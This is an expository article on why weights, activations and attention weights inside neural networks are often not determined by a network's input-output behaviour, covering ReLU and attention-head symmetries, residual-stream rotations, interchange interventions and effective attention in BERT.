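# Non-identifiability of internal quantities and what it means for interpreting neural networks

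## What it means for an internal quantity to be undetermined

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does some task well. The network passes each input through a series of layers, and each layer uses its weights to turn the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations depend on the input. The network's function is the rule that takes each possible input to its output, and it is all that a person who can only use the network from outside can observe.

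Researchers who interpret neural networks make claims about internal quantities, which are anything they can read off inside a network, such as a weight, an activation or an importance score. They might claim, for example, that one neuron responds to French text, or that a model attends to an earlier name when it predicts a pronoun. But two networks can differ in their internal quantities and still give the same output on every input, in which case tests of behaviour cannot reveal which of the two is running. An internal quantity is identifiable from some kind of evidence if that evidence leaves only one possible value for it, and non-identifiable otherwise. The idea comes from systems theory and statistics. Bellman and Åström (1970), in *On Structural Identifiability*, asked how much input-output measurements reveal about a system's internal structure, and Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification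 in Parametric Models*, developed a theory of the same problem for statistical models with finitely many parameters.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a stack of layers that communicate through one shared channel, the residual stream. An embedding table first gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), which starts the stream at that token's position. Every later layer reads from the vector at each position and adds its result to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns it into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns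 the scores into probabilities.

The network alternates between MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers and attention layers. An MLP layer works on each position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An attention layer moves information between positions and consists of attention heads that work in parallel.

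Each attention head has a query matrix Q, a key matrix K, a value matrix V and an output matrix O. To update a position with residual vector x using a position with residual vector y, the head computes a query Qx and a key Ky, and their dot product is a score. Softmax turns the scores for all positions into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head then computes a value Vy for each position, averages the values using the attention weights, multiplies the average by O, and adds the result to the residual stream at the position being updated.

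The score depends on Q and K only through their combined effect, so doubling every query and halving every key in a head leaves its scores, attention weights and output unchanged. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) writes out the general case, in which any invertible matrix can be applied to the queries if a compensating one is applied to the keys. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point about the residual stream. Setting aside the normalisation steps between layers, one can rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Such a rotation changes the individual entries of a residual vector, so it is a little odd to ask what the 17th entry means.

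### Two networks with one function

The same thing happens in a much smaller network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and the output 3·ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−x). The first neuron has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. For positive x, only this neuron is on, and the output is 6x. For negative x, only the second neuron is on, and the output is −x.

The network 0.6·ReLU(10x) + ReLU(−x) also gives 6x for positive x and −x for negative x, so it agrees with the previous network on every input. At x = 1, the first neuron has activation 2 in the previous network and 10 in this one, but both networks output 6.

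The reason is that ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weight by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c does not change its contribution to the output. This rescaling is a symmetry, meaning a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's outputs unchanged on every input. Swapping the two neurons is another, and real architectures have many more. The equivalence class is the set of all alternatives that we cannot distinguish using the available evidence. When the evidence is the complete function, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call this set a fibre. They call the weights identifiable up to a group of symmetries if those symmetries connect any two members of the same fibre. In the example, the equivalence class among two-neuron ReLU networks without constant terms contains every network in which,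 for some positive w and v, one neuron has incoming weight w and outgoing weight 6/w and the other has incoming weight −v and outgoing weight 1/v, in either order.

A quantity is invariant if it has the same value throughout the class. The product of the first neuron's incoming and outgoing weights is invariant: 2 × 3 and 10 × 0.6 both equal 6. This product is the slope of the function for positive x, which anyone can measure from the function's inputs and outputs. The set of inputs that activate the neuron is also invariant, and its activation at x = 2 is always twice its activation at x = 1.

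The size of the activation is not invariant, which affects even ordinary claims. Suppose a researcher reports that the first neuron responds more strongly to x = 1 than the second does to x = −1. This is true in the original network, where the activations are 2 and 1. But if we change the first neuron's incoming weight to 0.5 and its outgoing weight to 12, its activation becomes 0.5 and the report is false, even though the network computes the same function. Konda gives the general criterion that one can infer a property from the function only if the property is constant on each fibre.

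The criterion depends on which networks are considered. *What can be estimated?* (Maclaren and Nicholson, 2019) starts from a definition from causal inference that makes this explicit: a question is identifiable under a set of assumptions if it has the same answer in any two models that satisfy the assumptions and imply the same observations. Stronger assumptions can therefore make a quantity identifiable. If we admit only the network with the smallest sum of squared weights, the first neuron's incoming and outgoing weights must both equal √6, and its activation at x = 1 is about 2.45. This value depends on the added assumption, because the outputs alone do not determine it.

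An identifiable quantity may still be impossible to measure in practice. Maclaren and Nicholson stress that a question can have a unique but unstable answer, so that a tiny error in the data changes the answer greatly. Konda's result on attention layers gives an extreme example. It shows that in a simplified stack of these layers, the input-output function generically determines every layer's combined query-key matrix, expressed in the coordinates of the input. The proof uses inputs whose tokens nearly coincide. If ε is the spread of the tokens, the successive layers first affect the average output at orders ε², ε⁶, ε¹⁸ and ε⁵⁴. With a spread of 0.1, the fourth layer's contribution is of order 10⁻⁵⁴, which ordinary computer arithmetic would lose.

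### Three questions

Discussions of non-identifiability often run together three questions that have separate answers.

In the two-neuron network, the outputs determine the weights up to rescaling and order, which is a fairly benign case. Konda describes a worse case, in which three stacked attention layers process two tokens and the second layer always turns both tokens into the same vector. The third layer then averages two identical vectors, so the result is the same whatever the attention weights are. Nobody can tell from inputs and outputs even whether the third layer's score matrix is zero, and more inputs or higher precision would not help.

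A network's outputs can leave its weights undetermined but still determine the activations of interest on a given input. For example, doubling the queries and halving the keys changes the weights but leaves the residual stream exactly as it was. In the two-neuron network, the activations are undetermined too, but only in size. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) also distinguishes undetermined weights from undetermined activations, and studies the hidden structure that different realisations of one behaviour share. The problem also arises in neuroscience, where researchers compare activity in brains and artificial networks to learn about computation. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) starts from the difficulty that many distinct patterns of activity can support the same function. It proposes a solution similar to the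 √6 above, in which suitable constraints on the implementation make the geometry of the activations unique.

Knowing every weight and activation in a network may not determine a single explanation of it. If a model's weights are public, a researcher can have all of them and compute every activation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) grant in *Causal Abstraction* that such a researcher already knows, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts. But the researcher still lacks an algorithm in human terms that faithfully simplifies those facts, and there may be more than one.

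*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a very small example. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is "A or B", which always equals X. A circuit is the subset of components that carries out a behaviour, and the usual test for one is to set everything outside the candidate to zero and check whether the output is still right. A alone passes, B alone passes, and so do A and B together. A preference for smaller circuits rules out the pair, but A and B are exact copies, so no criterion that treats them alike can choose between them. The test therefore does not yield a single explanation, even though every fact about the system is known.

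### What access changes

All three questions are incomplete unless they specify what evidence is available. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but a magnet reveals the difference. For neural networks, the main levels of access are outputs only, recorded activations, and interventions.

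Someone who sees only a network's outputs can learn at most its function, and even that may take many inputs. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Finite Probes Suffice* that 2q + 1 randomly chosen inputs are almost always enough to determine the function of a network with q parameters, provided its nonlinear functions are analytic (smooth in a strong sense, as tanh is). No finite number is enough for ReLU networks, because a narrow bump can always fit between the inputs already tried. Symmetries remain even when the tester can choose any inputs. In one-layer attention with a single number as output, two heads with the same score matrix act as one head whose value vector is the sum of theirs, so the outputs don't determine the number of heads. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) therefore merges such heads before characterising what the function determines.

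Recorded activations can determine weights that outputs alone leave undetermined. In the two-neuron network, a single recording at x = 1 shows whether the first neuron reads 2 or 10, which gives its incoming weight, and the output of 6 then gives the outgoing weight. Sarangi and colleagues prove a general version for MLPs. If the nonlinear function is analytic, one-to-one and not a polynomial, it can be inverted at each layer, which leaves linear equations for the weights. With more inputs than the widest layer has neurons, those equations almost always have a single solution. A network with two layers of weights and 100 units at every stage needs 101 inputs, whereas the theorem about outputs alone requires 40,401 and determines only the function. For attention layers, their corresponding theorem shows that recorded layer outputs determine the function of every layer but not the separate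 query and key matrices.

Recordings also leave causal questions open. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a layer's activations accurately predict whether a language model will refuse a request. This may be because the layer causes the refusal, or because something earlier in the network affects both. Telling these apart requires changing the activations and watching the output. The tie between A and B is resolved the same way. If A is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the real system outputs 1, but an explanation that contains only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that contains only A, so the explanation that contains both is the only candidate that gets every case right.

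Forcing A to 1 is an interchange intervention because it gives A the value it would have had on the other input. In an interchange intervention, one replaces some activations with those from another input and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y and stores it at a certain location. The network outputs 6 on (1, 2, 3). To test the hypothesis, one runs the network on (4, 5, 6), saves the activations at that location, and pastes them into the same location during a new run on (1, 2, 3). If the location holds x + y, the network now has 9 from the second input and 3 from the first, and should output 12.

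An output of 6 would sink the hypothesis. An output of 12 supports it less than one might think, because this pair of inputs differs by 3 in every position, and any location that holds the sum of two of the numbers gives 12 as well. Taking the saved activations from (4, 7, 5) instead separates those rivals:

| What the location holds | Output after pasting from (4, 5, 6) | Output after pasting from (4, 7, 5) |
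|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| y + z | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| x only | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 16 |
| nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

Each swap can shrink the equivalence class, so Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for all pairs of inputs. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, which a computer can check. A language model has too many possible inputs to check every pair, so researchers test a sample. They also have to find the location, which Geiger and colleagues do by trying many candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a high success rate for one hypothesis does not rule out an equally high rate for a hypothesis that contradicts it.

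## Proofs about which weights compute the same function

Rescaling a neuron or swapping two neurons leaves the function of a ReLU network unchanged. Since about 1990, mathematicians have studied which other changes to the weights do this and whether the known changes connect every pair of networks with the same function. If they don't, a quantity can stay the same under every known change and still not be determined by the function.

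### Reordering, sign flips and rescaling

A network with one hidden layer of neurons computes

f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Each row of W₁ holds one neuron's incoming weights, and the matching column of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. The vectors b₁ and b₂ are biases, and σ is the nonlinear function that every neuron applies. If G and G′ are invertible matrices such that σ(Gz) = G′σ(z) for every z, we can replace W₁ with GW₁, b₁ with Gb₁, and W₂ with W₂G′⁻¹. The output stays the same because G′⁻¹ cancels the G′ that comes out of σ. Zhao and colleagues obtain most of the standard symmetries this way.

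Which matrices can move through depends on σ:

- A permutation matrix, which reorders the neurons, moves through any σ that acts on each neuron separately. Hecht-Nielsen described this symmetry in 1990. It gives n! orderings of a layer with n neurons.
- Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can flip the sign of a tanh neuron's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights. Together with reordering, this gives a layer of ten tanh neurons 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings.
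- ReLU lets through any positive rescaling of each neuron, so the equivalent settings form a continuous family. Any importance score based on the size of the incoming weights alone changes along it.
- In a linear network, where σ does nothing, every invertible matrix moves through.

In a deeper network, the same changes are available at every hidden layer.

A language model's unembedding matrix has another symmetry if we count the probabilities, rather than the logits, as the model's output. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so neither does adding the same vector to every token's row of the matrix. The angle between a feature direction and one token's unembedding vector is therefore undetermined, but the difference between two tokens' vectors stays the same under this shift.

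Sussmann proved in 1992 that reordering neurons and flipping signs are the only ways to change the weights of a tanh network with one hidden layer without changing its function, provided that the network is minimal, meaning that no smaller one computes the same function. Some condition like this is necessary because a neuron with outgoing weights of zero can have any incoming weights, and the outgoing weights of two identical neurons can be divided between them in any proportion. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) collects the results for other activation functions. The first four rows of the table are for networks whose inactive and duplicate neurons have already been removed.

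| Activation function | Known symmetries of a hidden layer | Is the list complete? |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | reordering, sign flips | yes |
| a family of S-shaped functions | reordering | yes |
| a power, zᵐ | reordering, any non-zero rescaling | yes, if m is large compared with the layer widths |
| none (linear network) | any invertible matrix | yes, if the hidden layers are equally wide |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | reordering, positive rescaling | for almost all weights |
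| ReLU, several hidden layers | reordering, positive rescaling | no |

### What ReLU adds

ReLU networks have extra symmetries because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Two neurons with opposite incoming weights can therefore act together as one linear neuron.

For example, suppose a network with inputs x and y has four neurons, which apply ReLU to x, −x, y and −y. If their outgoing weights are +1, −1, +1 and −1, the output is x + y. If the neurons instead apply ReLU to x + 2y, −x − 2y, −y and y, with the same outgoing weights, the output is (x + 2y) − y, which is also x + y. The original network has neurons that respond to x alone and the new one has none, so reordering and rescaling neurons cannot turn one network into the other. More generally, the first pair of neurons can produce any combination px + qy, as long as the second pair produces (1 − p)x + (1 − q)y.

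*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proves that this identity is the only source of symmetries specific to ReLU when there is one hidden layer. The other symmetries are reordering, rescaling and the degenerate cases that almost any network has, such as duplicate neurons.

Because ReLU has a corner at zero, a neuron with incoming weights a, bias b and outgoing weight v puts a crease in the function wherever a·x + b = 0. A smooth function can't produce a crease, so another network that computes the same function must have a neuron that creases it in the same place and by the same amount. But that neuron can be active on either side of the crease. Replacing v·ReLU(a·x + b) with v·ReLU(−a·x − b) preserves the crease and lowers the function by v(a·x + b), which is linear. If we do this to several neurons whose vectors va add up to zero, the function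 changes only by a constant, which we can cancel by adjusting the output bias.

Ramakrishnan gives a pair of networks that differ in this way:

- ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6
- ReLU(−x − y + 2) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(y + 1) − 10

The two networks agree on every input. When x and y are both 0, for instance, both output −6, but all three neurons are off in one network and on in the other. Unlike in the two-neuron example, the function does not determine which inputs activate each neuron, so a claim that a neuron fires on certain inputs can be true of one network and false of its equivalent.

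The pair also shows that some earlier statements were too strong. It satisfies the conditions of a 2023 lemma by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, under which reordering and rescaling should be the only symmetries. Zhao and colleagues summarise an older theorem as excluding further symmetries unless two neurons have the same crease, but the three creases here lie on three different lines.

Such cases are exceptional. Ramakrishnan shows that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries of a network with one output if three conditions hold: no outgoing weight is zero, no two neurons have proportional incoming weights and biases, and adding and subtracting some of the vectors va never gives zero. The set of weights that break any of these conditions has zero volume. The result extends to networks with several outputs.

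This is less reassuring than it seems, because training doesn't pick weights at random and can move a network towards the exceptional ones. Shahverdi and colleagues trained small image networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that satisfies the same identity. Many of the 64 neurons in the first layer had a partner with approximately the opposite incoming weights. This was especially common when the task was to reproduce the input image, where it helps to bypass the nonlinearity.

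### Deeper ReLU networks

Further symmetries arise when one ReLU layer feeds another. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) is zero up to x = 1 and then rises with slope 1. The inner neuron switches on at x = 0, but this doesn't affect the output until x = 1. We can therefore raise the inner bias to 0.5 and lower the outer bias to −1.5 without changing the function, even though the inner neuron now switches on at x = −0.5. By adjusting the two biases together, we can make it switch on at any point up to x = 1.

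Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, call this hiding. A neuron in the first hidden layer is hidden if every neuron in the second has a positive weight from it, no positive weight from any other neuron, and no positive bias. They give a complete description of almost all networks with two hidden layers in which the first is at least two neurons wide and no wider than the input. Apart from reordering and rescaling, the weights are undetermined in exactly three situations:

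- A second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias. Its inputs are never negative, so it never switches on.
- A second-layer neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias. It never switches off, and so acts linearly.
- The second layer hides a first-layer neuron.

All three depend only on the signs of the second layer's weights and biases, so they occupy a nonzero share of the space of weights, unlike the exceptions for one hidden layer. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that the identifiable share is between 38% and 77% when both hidden layers have two neurons, and between 99.0% and 99.5% when both have ten. Identifiability seems to become less likely with depth. According to Zhao and colleagues, experiments by Grigsby and colleagues found that deeper networks were more likely to have hidden symmetries.

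For deep networks with polynomial activation functions, checking each pair of neighbouring layers is enough to establish identifiability. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that this fails for ReLU. They construct three layers such that the first two together are identifiable, and so are the last two, but all three together are not. The last two layers are identifiable when they can receive any input, but in the full network they receive only what the first layer can produce, which may never exercise the nonlinearity needed to identify a weight.

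### Attention heads

An attention head has more freedom than a neuron, because nothing nonlinear stands between its query and key matrices, or between its value and output matrices. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, write the residual vectors of two tokens as rows x and y with D entries each. In a head of width d, the query is x·W_Q, the key is y·W_K and the value is y·W_V, where each matrix has D rows and d columns. (These are the matrices Q, K and V of the previous section, transposed.) Apart from a fixed scaling, the score is

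(x·W_Q)(y·W_K)ᵀ = x(W_Q·W_Kᵀ)yᵀ.

Replacing W_Q with W_Q·M and W_K with W_K·(M⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible d × d matrix M, leaves every score the same. The product W_Q·W_Kᵀ becomes W_Q·M·M⁻¹·W_Kᵀ, and M cancels. Similarly, each token contributes y·W_V·W_O to the head's output, multiplied by its attention weight, and replacing W_V with W_V·N and W_O with N⁻¹·W_O, for any invertible N, does not change that contribution.

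The function therefore does not determine the meaning of a single entry of a query vector. It also does not determine the angle between two queries, because M need not be a rotation. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) lists only rotations for queries and keys, which would preserve such angles. But it multiplies both by the same matrix, and more transformations leave the function unchanged if the keys get a compensating matrix instead.

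Tran and colleagues prove that these changes, along with reordering the heads, are all the symmetries of a multi-head attention layer. The theorem has three conditions, which both sets of weights must meet:

- No head is wider than the residual stream.
- In every head, W_Q·W_Kᵀ and W_V·W_O have the highest rank that the head's width allows.
- No two heads in the layer have the same W_Q·W_Kᵀ.

The main step of the proof shows that heads with different query-key products cannot cancel each other out. If their outputs add up to zero on every sequence of every length, each head's W_V·W_O must be zero. When two layers compute the same function, their difference is always zero, so each head in one layer must match a head in the other with the same query-key product and the same value-output product. Two factorizations of the same full-rank product can differ only by an invertible matrix between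 the factors, which gives M and N.

The invariants of a head are therefore W_Q·W_Kᵀ, which determines which tokens the head attends to, and W_V·W_O, which determines what it moves from them. These symmetries don't affect a claim about a head if we can restate it in terms of the two products.

In a head of width 64, M and N have 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries each, so the head's weights can move in 8,192 independent directions without changing the function the model computes. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 such heads each. Its 144 heads have 1,179,648 of these free directions in total, which is about 1% of the model's 124 million weights. The biases add a few more, because a key bias changes all the scores for a given query by the same amount, which doesn't affect the softmax output, and the output bias can take over the effect of a value bias. The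 1% is a poor guide to how far a given internal quantity can move, since moving the weights in these directions can change every entry of every query in the model.

Many newer models have less freedom because they use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. François and Ravera remark that this constrains the symmetry, and we can work out by how much. For two tokens t positions apart, the product in the score becomes W_Q·R_t·Wᵀ_K, where R_t rotates each pair at its own speed. M now cancels only if M·R_t·M⁻¹ = R_t for every t, which means M can only rotate and stretch each pair separately. That leaves two free dimensions per pair, or 64 for a head of width 64, down from 4,096. The value-output freedom is unaffected, so 4,160 of the 8,192 dimensions remain. The choice of coordinates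 is no longer completely arbitrary, because the function can determine which part of a query belongs to which rotation speed.

In many models, several query heads also share one set of keys and values. These query heads must then use the same M and N, so the number of free dimensions depends on the number of key-value heads. A layer with 32 query heads of width 64 would have 262,144 free dimensions if each head had its own keys and values. With 8 shared sets, it has 65,536, and rotary encoding reduces this to 33,280.

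These results do not give a complete list of symmetries for a whole transformer. The theorem of Tran and colleagues assumes that one can feed any vectors into the attention layer and see its full output. Inside a model, the layer receives only what earlier layers produce, and later layers may discard part of its output. Tran and colleagues also give symmetries for a full block with an MLP and normalisation, but they do not prove that there are no others. In January 2026, Shahverdi and colleagues described the identifiability of deep softmax attention as an open problem. Konda's theorem covers a simplified stack, for almost all weights.

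### One rotation of the residual stream

Elhage and colleagues observed that, setting normalisation aside, one can rotate the whole residual stream without changing the function the model computes. This symmetry is also exact with RMSNorm, the form of normalisation many current models use. RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, up to a constant. Rotating a vector does not change its length, so rotating before normalising gives the same result as rotating after.

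Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, write out what must happen to each weight matrix. With residual vectors as rows and R as the rotation, the rules are:

- Matrices that write to the stream (the token embeddings, W_O and the MLP's output matrix) become W·R.
- Matrices that read from it (W_Q, W_K, W_V, the MLP's input matrix and the unembedding) become Rᵀ·W.

R has to be the same throughout the model, because every layer adds its output to the same vector. If that vector has 768 entries, the choice of R has 294,528 free dimensions. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by a learned factor, which has to be merged into the matrices that multiply the result before R can be applied.

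LayerNorm, the older method that GPT-2 uses, subtracts the average of the entries before dividing. This singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, and only rotations that preserve that direction are exact symmetries. Gong and colleagues tested this in a randomly initialised transformer with about a million weights. With RMSNorm and a shared rotation, the predicted probabilities did not change noticeably. With LayerNorm they shifted very slightly, and giving each matrix its own rotation shifted them more. The LayerNorm shift may not be as small in a trained model, which has more structure than a random one.

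The rotation also changes the two products that describe a head. W_Q·W_Kᵀ becomes Rᵀ·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·R, and W_V·W_O changes in the same way. Their entries are therefore invariant only if we hold the stream's coordinates fixed, but their eigenvalues and singular values are always invariant under the rotation. The rotation also preserves the lengths of residual vectors and the angles between them, so it doesn't undermine a claim that two feature directions are nearly perpendicular.

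### Symmetries that hold only on given inputs

All the symmetries so far preserve the output on every possible input. Researchers usually compare networks on only a finite set of inputs, where many more changes to the weights can go unnoticed. Suppose we test the earlier network 3·ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−x) only at x = 1, where it outputs 6. We can replace its second neuron with 5·ReLU(x), which contributes 5, and lower the first neuron's outgoing weight from 3 to 0.5, so that it contributes 1. The output at x = 1 is still 6, but the output at x = −1 drops from 1 to 0.

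*Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general recipe for changing the weights of a layer of H neurons without changing its outputs on k test inputs, where H is larger than k. One chooses k neurons whose activations on those inputs form an invertible matrix. The incoming and outgoing weights of all the other neurons can then change freely, and solving a linear system gives the outgoing weights that the chosen neurons need to restore the original outputs. If each neuron has n incoming and m outgoing weights, the freedom has (H − k)(m + n) dimensions.

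An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons that read and write 768 numbers each. If we test it on 100 token vectors, the recipe leaves 2,972 × 1,536 dimensions free, or about 97% of the layer's weights, excluding biases. These weights affect the rest of the model only through the layer's output, so the whole model behaves exactly as before on those tokens. On the next prompt, most of the altered layers would presumably produce different outputs from the original.

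### Functions that have a symmetry of their own

Some functions respond in a regular way to a change in their input. For example, an ideal image classifier gives the same answer for a picture and its mirror image. Shahverdi and colleagues prove that if a network computing such a function is identifiable, up to the removal of inactive or duplicate neurons, then every layer must also respond to the change in a regular way.

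The proof starts by altering the classifier's first layer so that it mirrors each picture before processing it. The altered network has different weights but computes the same function, because mirroring a picture doesn't change the classifier's output. By identifiability, a known symmetry must connect the two sets of weights. For a tanh network, this can only be a reordering of neurons with some sign flips. Mirroring the picture must therefore reorder the hidden activations and flip some of their signs. For example, in tanh(2x + y) + tanh(x + 2y), swapping x and y swaps the activations of the two neurons.

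Shahverdi and colleagues looked for this pattern in small tanh networks trained on images. During the second half of training, they added a penalty for responding differently to mirrored images. Most first-layer neurons were either symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with its sign flipped. In a similar network with eight attention heads, mirroring the image approximately mirrored most heads' attention patterns, and two heads also swapped roles. The GELU networks fit the pattern less well, as expected from their many pairs of opposite neurons, which make the weights non-identifiable. The theorem also doesn't cover skip connections, where a layer adds its output to its input, so it does not yet apply to transformers with a residual stream.

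## Attention weights that leave the output unchanged

The symmetries of a head's query and key matrices change those matrices without changing its attention weights. The attention weights can often change too without affecting the head's output on a given input, because many different weighted averages of the tokens can give the same result. How much attention each token received therefore cannot be determined from the output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved this and measured the effect in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

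### Counting the alternatives

Suppose a head processes n tokens, and let t₁ to tₙ be their value vectors multiplied by the output matrix. If a position has attention weights a₁ to aₙ, the head adds a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + … + aₙtₙ to the residual stream at that position. If we stack t₁ to tₙ as the rows of a matrix T and write the weights as a row vector a, this output is a·T. Stacking the weight vectors for all positions as the rows of a matrix A gives the output of the whole head, A·T.

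If we add a change z to the attention weights a, the output becomes a·T + z·T, which is the same as before whenever z·T = 0. These changes form the left null space of T. Its dimension is n minus the rank of T (the number of linearly independent rows). The rank can't exceed the head's width d, because each value vector has only d entries. The null space therefore has at least n − d dimensions, which is at least 64 for a head of width 64 that reads 128 tokens.

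Attention weights also have to be positive and sum to one. To preserve the sum, the entries of z must add up to zero. This adds one equation, which leaves at least n − d − 1 dimensions. Positivity doesn't remove any more dimensions, because softmax never produces a weight of zero, so we can move some distance in each remaining direction before a weight reaches zero.

For example, suppose a head of width 1 attends to three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2, and we ignore the output matrix. The weights (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) give 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1, and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. The formula gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 free dimension, which is the direction (1, −2, 1). The weights (s, 1 − 2s, s) therefore output 1 for any s between 0 and 0.5, so the middle token could have almost all of the attention or almost none.

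Weights that produce the same output can be much closer together when attention is concentrated. The weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) output 0.15, and any other weights with that output must give the first token between 0.85 and 0.925. The output therefore shows that the first token gets most of the attention, but doesn't determine the exact weights.

### Effective and efficient attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that does not affect the output. They split each row of weights into a part inside the null space and a part perpendicular to it, and call the perpendicular part effective attention. In the example, effective attention is (0, 0.2, 0.4) for both sets of weights that output 1. These numbers add up to 0.6, so they are not a probability distribution. Effective attention can also have negative entries.

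BERT's heads have width 64. Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical up to 64 tokens, where the null space contains only zero, and their correlation fell as passages got longer. BERT's input has a separator token after each segment of text. Earlier work had found that heads in the middle layers attend heavily to these separators, and had used gradients to argue that this attention does nothing. Brunner and colleagues found that the peak on the separators disappeared in effective attention.

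*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) repeated the comparison on five language tasks, using a classifier that sorts attention maps by visual pattern. A vertical stripe in a map usually means that many tokens attend to a separator. In a task about whether one sentence implies another, the share of maps with such a stripe fell from 27.9% to 11.5% with effective attention. The share with blocks, which may reflect the meaning or syntax of a sentence, rose from 4.5% to 32.6%. The changes were much smaller in a sentiment task. Effective attention generally gave less weight to separators and punctuation, but not to the special token that BERT puts at the start of its input for classification. Brunner and colleagues had seen attention to that token vanish too, but only in one example, and they warned against generalising from it.

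However, effective attention depends on an arbitrary choice of how to divide a constant between the values and the output bias. Suppose we add 1 to every value in the example, making them 1, 2 and 3. Because the attention weights sum to one, the head's output rises by exactly 1 whatever the weights are, and we can cancel this by changing the output bias. This is a same-function rewrite, but it changes the effective attention for (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) to about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). If we instead subtract 1 from the original values, the effective attention is zero for all three tokens. BERT has both value and output biases, so such a shift might also change the patterns in its effective attention.

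Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, proposed an alternative that avoids this problem, although their aim was to make the result a probability distribution. Their efficient attention removes only changes to the attention weights that sum to zero and leave the output the same. Its weights therefore always sum to one, and adding a constant to every value does not affect them.

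| Attention weights | Output | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 1 | (0, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 1 | (0, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.15 | (0, 0.03, 0.06) | (0.76, 0.33, −0.09) |

The last row shows that efficient attention can be negative, contrary to what Naim and Asher say they prove. Their proof by induction on the number of tokens fails because the remaining weights no longer sum to one when we drop a token, so the induction hypothesis doesn't apply.

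Efficient attention gives one answer for each equivalence class only because of an added rule. The rule is to choose, from all sets of numbers that sum to one and give the right output, the set with the smallest sum of squares. The same kind of rule gave the value √6 in the two-neuron network.

### Which weights the queries and keys can produce

An attention head can use only weights that it can compute from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that Brunner and colleagues left this constraint out of their proof. If queries and keys each have 64 entries, the matrix of scores for all pairs of tokens has rank at most 64, so the head can produce an alternative set of attention weights only if a score matrix within that limit yields them.

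To test how much this matters, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to classify film reviews. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens, they generated 1,000 random alternative sets of attention weights and inverted the softmax to find the scores each set would need. In every case, the rank of the score matrix equalled the number of tokens, which is higher than the head can produce. They concluded that attention is more identifiable than it had seemed, and hypothesized that narrower keys make it more identifiable still.

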